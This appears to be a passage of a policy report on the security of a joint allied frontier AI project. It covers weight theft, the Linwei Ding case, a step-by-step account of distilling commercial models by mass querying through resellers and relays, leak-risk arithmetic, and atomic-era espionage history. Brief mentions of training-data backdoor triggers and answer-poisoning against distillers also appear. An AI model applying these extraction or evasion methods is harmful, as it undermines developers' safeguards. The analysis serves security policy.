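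The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the higher ones, mostly over whether the protection justified the lost productivity. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered them essential against states. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the study is a better guide to how secrets leak than to how much security measures would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could start on ISL3 today but might need government help with ISL4 and ISL5.

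### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an AI company's employee. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The trade secrets covered the infrastructure for training and running large models: Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

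Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. He still had the files when he resigned, about 19 months after the first uploads, which suggests that nobody at Google had noticed the uploads, or at least that nobody had acted on them.

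In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because prosecutors had not proved this, but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

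On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four Chinese investment entities, which are listed in IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Beijing strongly objected, according to ABC News's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

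The ruling is about what Ding knew and intended, so it doesn't settle whether the Chinese state could have gained from the files. In his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But the case suggests that a damaging leak can happen without a spy service being involved. An engineer who wants to start a company has his own motive and no foreign handler whom counter-intelligence officers might spot.

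RAND's ISL3 measures are aimed at this sort of thief, since software that monitors outgoing files has a fair chance of catching someone who uploads 2,000 pages. They would do much less against an engineer who remembered the important parts and resigned. If a disorganised thief could copy files for 11 months at a company as rich and technically skilled as Google, a trained one could presumably do better.

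### Distillation, step by step

Distillation needs no insider. Engineers call the model that gives the answers the teacher, and the one that learns from them the student.

1. The distiller opens accounts with the teacher's developer or with a company that resells access, then writes prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as finding errors in computer code.
2. A program sends the prompts, often millions of them, and saves the answers. Where possible, the prompts also get the teacher to write out its reasoning, because a worked solution contains more to learn from than a bare result.
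3. The distiller throws away bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the arithmetic.
4. Training then adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the answers that remain.
5. The distiller tests the student, finds where it is still weak, and collects more answers there.

The fourth step uses the same mathematics as ordinary training. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *x* is a prompt and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the quantity

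−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far. The total is zero if the student is certain of every token the teacher chose, and grows as the student finds them more surprising. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the tokens it didn't choose. An outsider usually sees only the finished text and so learns less from each answer.

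A billion tokens of English text take up about four gigabytes, one five-hundredth the size of a two-terabyte weights file, and they leave the data centre as ordinary answers to customers. Limits on outgoing data, which make stealing weights slow and conspicuous, therefore do not protect against distillation. But the distiller usually has to start with a fairly capable student model, so it still needs chips and engineers.

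### The September 2026 advisory

The main official account of Chinese distillation is a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

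American AI companies block customers in China, so the distillers went through intermediaries. Some used cloud providers, or resellers that strip out information about the user. Others used a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations", or bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, the distillers' software automatically switched to another. They also checked the quality of the answers, in case a provider was deliberately making them worse.

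The agencies recommend that AI companies take three immediate actions. They should look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that go straight to maximum use. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. They should also share information with one another, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread across several providers may look small to each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already agreed in April 2026 to share information about distillation. In the same month, the White House promised to pass intelligence on the campaigns to American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

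The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, a claim that is harder to establish than the harvesting. They say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues object to the figure for a different reason. It covers only the final training run, and analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. They attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to its own improvements in method, along with distillation.

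Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so those two models could only have contributed to later versions. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

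### Is it theft?

China rejects the accusation. Its embassy called similar claims in an April White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Distillation is a common technique. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described it as "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The complaint against the Chinese companies is mostly about how they obtained the models' answers. Just Security points to fraudulent accounts and the deliberate evasion of defences in the campaigns revealed in February 2026. Mahmood testified to a House committee that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and others that month of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities.

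Breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily a crime. Lohn told the commission he was not certain whether American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibits hostile distillation. In April 2026 senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which he thought might make the practice more clearly illegal but might be too weak to deter it. "Theft" is therefore a contested word for taking outputs, though not for copying a weights file or Ding's 2,000 pages. The distinction matters less for a laboratory's security, since the rival gets the capability either way.

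How much capability distillation yields is also disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in the April memo that as defences improve, companies that build on distillation should have little confidence in the models they produce. If he is right, distillation is a smaller threat than the advisory implies.

### What China wants from stolen AI

Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks China had limited reason to steal American AI until recently. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap, freely available models as widely as possible. For that purpose, a model only has to be good enough. Chinese open models now undercut American services and reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier.

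China also has reasons to distrust American technology. It blocks American AI services, and in April 2026 the American commerce secretary told the Senate that China had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale to it. A foreign supplier might cut China off in a crisis, and a foreign model might contain hidden triggers. Lohn cites research showing that an attacker can plant a trigger by adding as few as 250 documents to the training data. A state with these worries might hesitate to rely on stolen weights, but it has less to fear from a stolen method that its own engineers can check.

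Models that can hack have strengthened the motive for theft. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, so a government that wanted to know what the model could do might have to steal it. The company also held a backlog of thousands of unfixed software flaws. For an intelligence service, that list could be worth as much as the model, and the flaws would be useful long before a Chinese laboratory could build an equivalent model.

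Lohn writes that Chinese actors already pursue all the main ingredients of frontier AI. The state has tried to attract researchers through recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program and to coerce others into returning, while companies smuggle in chips and harvest model outputs. He considers these incentives mixed and doesn't claim to know how much of China's progress comes from theft. His account suggests that China is unlikely to put all its effort into stealing one weights file. A partner that held no weights but had a few experienced researchers, or early access to a hacking model, could still be a worthwhile target for espionage.

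### What changes when allies join

Members of a joint project have to share methods. A government that pays for a tenth of a training run will want its engineers to learn how to do the next one. RAND's main defence conflicts with this because it depends on keeping most information from most people. A project could give each country its own compartment, which would prevent any one member from leaking the whole method but also from continuing alone after a quarrel. Mixed teams would spread the knowledge among all the members, but a weakness in any one of them would then expose more of it.

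Many of a project's researchers would come from national laboratories, universities and companies, and would return there with what they had learned. A company would treat an employee who took knowledge to a new employer as a security problem, but an allied government may have sent its researchers for that purpose. Vetting can reduce the danger but not remove it, as shown by Klaus Fuchs, who spied from inside the wartime atomic bomb project.

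Allies may also spy on each other rather than wait for someone to disclose information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recall that in 2004 Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Australia was East Timor's friend and donor. A project that defended itself only against China would overlook the threat from members who wanted more than their agreed share.

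Giving partners access only through an interface avoids sharing the training methods, but it adds accounts through which someone can collect outputs. A distiller could break into a partner's account, buy access from a dishonest contractor or set up a front company in the partner country. The developer would struggle to notice, because legitimate use can look similar. The warning signs in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory include heavy use by new accounts and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise, and a health ministry that moved its records office onto the model in one week would produce both. The developer could ask to see what the ministry was sending, but a government might well refuse, since those requests would contain its citizens' data.

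The advice to alter suspicious answers would be especially awkward between governments. A partner that knew its supplier did this could never be fully sure it was getting the model's real answers, and a false alarm could degrade a public service without anyone there knowing why. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 already contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. Allies could reduce the problem by agreeing that the supplier may block or slow an account but never secretly change its answers. That rule would take away one of the supplier's few defences against distillation.

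A partner state could also distill the model. If it fears losing access, it has a good reason to train a fallback model on the frontier model's answers while it still can, and it may see nothing wrong in doing so. The partners would have to settle in their agreement whether this is allowed. The leading state might instead distill a smaller model itself and give its allies the weights, much as Google makes Gemini Flash from its larger models. The allies would then have a model that nobody else could switch off, and a thief who stole it from them would get a less capable model than the frontier one.

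## Whether adding partners makes a leak more likely, and what a leak would cost

Adding partners to a joint project makes a leak more likely if those partners would otherwise build nothing, because every partner can lose whatever it has access to. If they would otherwise run projects of their own, those could leak too, and one shared project might be safer.

### A simple model

Suppose each site or partner has some chance *p* of leaking the model in a given year. Suppose also that the leaks are independent, meaning that a leak in one place makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. The model stays secret only if everyone keeps it secret, so the chance of at least one leak among *n* sites or partners is

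*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* for a real laboratory, so the figures below only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| One national project at 10% | 10% |
| The same project plus three partners at 3% each | 18% |
| The same project plus two partners at 3% and one at 20% | 32% |
| The same project plus ten partners at 3% each | 34% |
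| Three separate projects at 15% each | 39% |

Adding three careful partners nearly doubles the national project's risk of a leak. Replacing one of them with a careless partner raises the risk almost as much as adding seven more careful ones, so the choice of partners can matter as much as their number. Over five years at these rates, the national project would have a 41 per cent chance of leaking at least once, and the project with three careful partners would have a 63 per cent chance.

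At least one leak is more than twice as likely from three separate projects as from the merged project with three careful partners. Each separate project has a higher risk because it has less money and government help. The merged project stays safer until each partner's risk reaches about 12 per cent, the value of *q* at which 0.9 × (1 − *q*)³ equals 0.85³.

This comparison assumes that the three separate projects are the only ones. If three allies built their own models while the United States continued with its own, four projects could leak, with a combined risk of 45 per cent. The American project's 10 per cent risk would then count on both sides of the comparison. Merging would be safer as long as each ally was less likely to leak as a partner than on its own.

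### What the allies would do otherwise

Most allies could not realistically run a separate frontier project instead of joining a shared one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that the cost of keeping up with the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. It concludes that a state with little existing capability can control how it runs and governs AI models, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. If such a state stayed out of a joint project, it would probably buy access to someone else's model. The right comparison is then between 10 and 18 per cent, which means that adding partners makes a leak more likely.

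Several allies together might manage more than one alone. Belfield suggests that if the United States shut its allies out, they could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian researchers and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. He considers this very much a second-best option for them and doubts it would be fully credible, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States to defend them against China.

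The model also treats every leak as equally bad. A project a year behind the frontier would have little worth stealing that wasn't already freely available in open models, so counting its leaks in full makes merging look better than it is. The case of three separate projects fits the leading American companies better than the allies, since each of those companies has a frontier model that could be stolen.

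### Where the assumptions fail

Leaks at different projects are unlikely to be independent, because the projects buy from the same suppliers. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. A hidden flaw in one widely used chip or program could expose every project at once.

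Whether or not the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of them all. In the example, that is between 10 and 19 per cent for the merged project and between 15 and 45 per cent for the three separate projects. If one shared flaw caused all the leaks at the separate projects, their combined risk would be only 15 per cent, and merging might raise the chance of a leak. However, that flaw would expose three models instead of one.

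The value of *p* also depends on how hard attackers try. A merged project would be an obvious choice for an intelligence service's few top-priority operations. In the example, the leading state's own risk would have to rise from 10 to about 33 per cent before the merged project became as likely to leak as the three separate ones. That is a big increase, but not an absurd one if the project went from being an ordinary target to a major power's top priority.

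Partners could also lower the risk by sharing intelligence about spies and planned attacks. If that halved every risk, to 5 per cent for the leading state and 1.5 per cent for each partner, the total would be about 9 per cent, slightly less than the risk of a purely national project. But protection counts as a benefit of partnership only if the leading state couldn't have arranged it alone. Hiring more guards and vetting its own staff wouldn't count, because it can do both without allies.

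### Private, national or allied

Belfield ranked three kinds of Western project on seven properties, with 1 the best and 3 the worst.

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: it keeps the model from people who might misuse it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it deploys nothing before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
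| Non-adversarial: it avoids a race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it doesn't provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by whoever runs it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks the national project first on security because a government can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and computers. He ranks private companies last. In 2024, he found that none of them met SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. He places the allied project in between, and thinks the American worry that partners would let in spies is legitimate and serious. But he points out that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, who have been able to reassure it about their security.

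The allied project's second place on security depends on Belfield's assumption that its computing clusters would be in the United States and guarded by American agencies. A project that gave each partner a copy of the weights would be harder to protect and might not rank above a well-defended company. The table also doesn't show how large the gaps between ranks are. The allied project beats the national project on all five properties other than security and feasibility, so someone who cared mainly about theft would choose the national project only if its lead on security was more than slight.

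Belfield's reasons for his other rankings are also relevant to espionage. A rival that feared a surprise attack from a purely American project might respond with spying, cyberattacks or even military threats. Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten it less, because a leader would find it hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret. If he is right, adding partners could reduce the number of serious attacks on the project, even though it also creates new openings for them.

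### One Western project or several

The most detailed argument about merging is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought. It considers whether the West should merge its separate efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and focuses mostly on American projects.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would have more money for security than any one of the separate projects, and would probably get the best protection the government could offer. But it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a merged project that grew much larger than the separate ones combined could be easier to get into.

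Forethought is unsure whether merging projects would make theft of the model weights more or less likely. It expects merging to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

Much of the disagreement is about how many projects a government could protect to a high standard. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's view that companies may need government help to prevent theft by states. She takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a badly secured central project could damage national security more than the present arrangement. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the American government couldn't protect several projects, though it says its researchers are not security experts. The security argument for merging companies'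 projects would be strong if the government had enough skilled staff to protect only one, but would mostly disappear if it could protect three or four.

Pooling the partners' chips would probably let a merged project build a dangerous model sooner than any of the separate projects could, leaving it less time to prepare its defences. It would therefore be fairer to compare how secure each arrangement was when it reached the same capability, rather than on the same date.

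Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A small group in control of the only advanced models could more easily seize control of the state, because no competitor could expose its wrongdoing.

Involving several governments might reduce that danger. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. According to the paper, such a project would probably be more secure than private companies because governments would be more involved, but could be harder to secure than an American government project because it would have more participants. Belfield ranks the three in the same order. Both judgements are based on reasoning rather than data on real leaks.

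The 2026 proposal is also meant to reduce the motive for theft. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of its equity and cheap, restricted access to its models. A country with a stake in the project would have less to gain from stealing the models' weights. This might work for a middle-sized state, but it is less likely to satisfy a rival that wants to use a model for military purposes without anyone's permission.

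### How far open models trail

The harm a leak does depends partly on how soon the thief could have had the same capability anyway. A rough measure of this is how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by testing an open model, finding the closed models that perform about as well, and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

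Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other measurements, including some that combine many kinds of ability.

| Measurement | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a steady narrowing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had shrunk, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range, and the overall gap it measures grew slightly. The two organisations use different tests, so small differences between their estimates may mean little.

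Measuring a lag in months can also obscure a large difference in what models can do. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. The best models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. At that time, a thief who stole one of the best models would have gained an ability that no open model offered.

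However, open models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The safeguards on the open models AISI examined also did little to stop its testers. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare before criminals get comparable tools, and a leak from a joint project would shorten that time.

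The lag between open and closed models probably understates what a thief could gain. AISI and Epoch AI compare open models with closed models that developers have announced, but a spy inside a laboratory might steal an unreleased one. Leaks may also have shortened the lag, if Z.ai, Moonshot AI and others distilled American models as the American agencies allege. Without this copying, open models might be further behind, and a stolen model would stay valuable for longer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that if leading developers neither published nor leaked their methods, other groups would have to rely on open knowledge, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

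### How secrets lose their value

The cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, presents an economic model in which each state, company or criminal group weighs a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. In the model, better hardware, more efficient methods and the spread of knowledge lower that cost, so more of them find the capability worth acquiring. Controls on chips and cloud computing raise the cost again for a while, but the authorities have a growing number of groups to watch. The controls can therefore weaken even if the government never relaxes them.

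Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. If that continues, a capability that took $1 billion of compute would cost about $350 million a year later and $125 million after two years, even if chips didn't improve. Real costs may fall faster or slower.

Sytsma concludes that controls give governments a limited time, which they should use to prepare defences. He recommends concentrating on the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with AI, since these may stay scarce after the models have become common. On this view, a leak shortens the time available to prepare, but the models would not have stayed secret for ever anyway.

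*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a formula for roughly valuing the delay. The paper is about whether developers should publish their weights, but a theft raises a similar question. Suppose a rival will get a capability after an average wait of 1/λ years, and later harm is discounted at a rate of ρ per year. The capability then does λ/(λ + ρ) as much harm as it would if the rival had it from the start. Keeping the secret prevents the remaining ρ/(λ + ρ).

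With a discount rate of 5 per cent, keeping the secret prevents a third of the harm if the average wait is ten years, but less than 2 per cent if it is four months. The paper notes that controlling a model can still be the better choice, however quickly a rival would catch up, if the danger of misuse is severe enough or an irreversible release would do enough harm.

Any health or tax records that a joint project pooled, however, would stay useful to spies long after a better model had replaced the one trained on them.

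### When a few months matter

The main reason not to be reassured by a short lag is that progress may be speeding up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means the leading models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the lagging models can. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend, so the difference may now be larger.

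The harm from a leak could grow much further if AI models take over more of the work of improving AI. A thief could use the stolen model to develop better methods and then better models, so an initial gain of a few months might keep growing. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that as AI begins to accelerate its own development, the United States must not let its progress help China's security services. A short lead could also matter for safety. Forethought's 2026 proposal argues that during a very rapid advance, the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, because the developer could use that time to make its models safer. A developer whose weights a rival had just stolen would find it much harder to pause.

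In the formula from *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, believing that the next few months will be decisive amounts to choosing a very high discount rate, ρ. If ρ is 3 instead of 0.05, keeping the secret for an average of four months prevents half of the harm. People can therefore agree on how far behind a rival is and still disagree greatly about how much harm a leak would do.

A thief would need chips as well as the stolen weights to start this kind of acceleration, because it would have to run many copies of the model and test the ideas they produced. China has far less compute than the United States, so it would probably gain less from the same model than an American laboratory would.

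The leak model and the lag estimates together show roughly how much of its lead a project risks by adding partners. In the illustrative example, three careful partners raise the yearly chance of a leak by about 8 percentage points. If one leak shortens the project's lead by four to seven months, the average loss is 10 to 17 days a year. Partners whose money, chips and researchers sped up the project by more than that would increase its expected lead. This calculation treats every month of lead as equally valuable, which people who expect a rapid acceleration would reject. It also assumes that a leak is a single event. A spy who stayed in place could pass on each new model and method as the project developed it, keeping the rival close behind until someone caught him.

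## What earlier secret projects between allies show

For more than seven years, Klaus Fuchs passed Moscow secrets from inside the British and American atomic bomb programmes, moving between the two as the allies moved their scientists. Allies have since shared uranium centrifuges, a stealth fighter and intercepted communications, and have lost secrets from all three. Nobody can calculate a yearly leak rate from these cases, because they include only the leaks that were discovered. They are better evidence of who leaks, what a thief can do with the material, and how partners treat each other afterwards.

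### The wartime atomic bomb

The first serious leak from the Allied atomic bomb effort came from inside one government, before there was a joint project. In July 1941 a British committee reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form such a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Britain gave the report to American scientists the same summer. Moscow had it by October, the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). According to a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, the leak almost certainly came from John Cairncross, a British civil servant.

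In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to merge much of their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They expected pooling to be faster and thought building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Under the terms reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would tell a third party anything about the project without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problem could share everything, but a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve any exchange about the design and operation of large plants. Because the United States was paying far more, Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

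Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, came to the United States with the British mission. The fullest early account of his case is *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. British officials had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a communist, but they had no way to check the reports and vouched for him anyway. The Americans accepted this assurance without asking for its basis, because Britain was a sovereign country.

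In New York, Fuchs was one of three Britons with complete access to the work on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. From August 1944 to June 1946 he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He gave the Soviet Union extensive written data on the work in both places, and continued to pass it information after the war from Harwell, the British atomic laboratory.

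Historians have identified three other Soviet spies at Los Alamos, all of them American. David Greenglass was an army machinist, and Theodore Hall was a teenage physicist when he volunteered to spy. Both appear with Fuchs in the laboratory's article about the third, *Oscar Seborer*. Seborer passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, but historians did not identify him until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

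Excluding the British would therefore not have kept the bomb secret, though it would have kept out the most damaging spy and closed one of Moscow's best routes into the project. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the American project mainly through Britain, because the two programmes had partly merged. Another British physicist, Alan Nunn May, worked on the Canadian part of the project and gave uranium samples to a Soviet officer.

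About 200,000 people worked on the three countries' projects. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that only a few hundred knew enough to give Russia sweeping data, partly because managers told most staff only what their own jobs required. This restriction limited what the average employee could reveal, but it did not limit Fuchs, whose job required him to know almost everything, or prevent Greenglass from learning far more than his job required.

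The committee's staff also recorded that American scientists agreed almost unanimously that they could not have built the bomb in the time available without British and Canadian colleagues. If they were right, a purely American project would have lost less to spies but taken longer while the country was at war.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Estimates of how much spying sped up the work have grown over the years. Earl Long, a chemist who had worked with Fuchs, thought Fuchs's information had sped it up by a year, according to The Press' *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950). In 1951 the Joint Committee's staff estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and a fourth suspect had together sped it up by 18 months or more. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's research, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date without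 espionage, about two to three years after the actual test.

These are all informed guesses, though only Holloway had Soviet archives and interviews to draw on. The strongest support for a large saving is the work that spies let Soviet scientists skip. Plutonium atoms split on their own often enough to ruin a simple bomb that fires one piece into another, so the designers at Los Alamos had to compress the plutonium with explosives instead, a method called implosion. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so the problem was new to them when Fuchs reported it. His description of the solution became the basis of their first bomb.

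However, the Soviet designers couldn't be sure that Fuchs was reliable, so they had to check everything themselves. Soviet leaders had also left the British report of 1941 unused for about a year, while the German army advanced on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, when it was public knowledge that the bomb worked.

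Building the industry took most of the next four years. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, had first promised a bomb in 1947, but the programme ran into problems, including a year-long reactor shutdown. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, even though Fuchs had passed on data about the American enrichment method. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project that year, including some 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

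Stolen information could also mislead. Fuchs sent Moscow an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet officials gave it to one team of physicists but not to another. The second team, which included Andrei Sakharov, checked the first team's design and concluded that it wouldn't work. Sakharov then proposed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

### The cut-off of 1946

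Congress ended the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain in the summer of 1946, when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. British police did not arrest Fuchs until February 1950, so his case cannot have caused the decision, although writers sometimes blame him for it.

The quarrel was about who would benefit from the wartime work. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson's account from inside the State Department, describes it without mentioning Fuchs. Britain wanted American help with large reactors to make plutonium. American officials were reluctant to help build them in a country that would be so exposed in another war. They also worried that a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, where talks on international control of atomic energy were about to begin. Truman had signed a promise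 of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but he now said that it covered only basic science. The McMahon Act then made most exchanges illegal.

The spy case that influenced the debate over the McMahon bill was Alan Nunn May's. News of the Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, and helped those who wanted strict secrecy. The Quebec Agreement was still secret, so most members of Congress did not know what their government had promised Britain when they cut off cooperation.

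Britain still had some leverage, because the two countries were splitting new uranium ore equally. By late 1947 ore was piling up in Britain while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the United States got most of the ore and in return agreed to exchange information in nine limited areas. Arneson notes that Britain wanted more, but the Act prevented it.

Fuchs's arrest may have delayed a reconciliation, but it didn't cause the break. American talks with Britain and Canada on a fuller partnership were still going on in mid-December 1949, a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1949). According to *What's the Context?* (2020), by a British government historian, the governments suspended the talks when Fuchs was arrested, but the arrest did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, which American reluctance had already strained.

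Both countries tightened their vetting. The FBI had taken over background checks on American atomic staff in 1947, and in 1952 Britain began "positive vetting", in which investigators look into a person's life instead of only checking existing files for something against them. Britain tested its own atomic bomb the same year. The two countries resumed sharing information on weapon design only in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force.

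For an ally considering a joint AI project, the twelve-year break in US-British nuclear cooperation is at least as worrying as the spying. Britain had contributed early research, scientists and ore, but the plants and most of the know-how were in the United States. The United States could withdraw without any leak to justify it, and it resumed cooperation after Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons alone.

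### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

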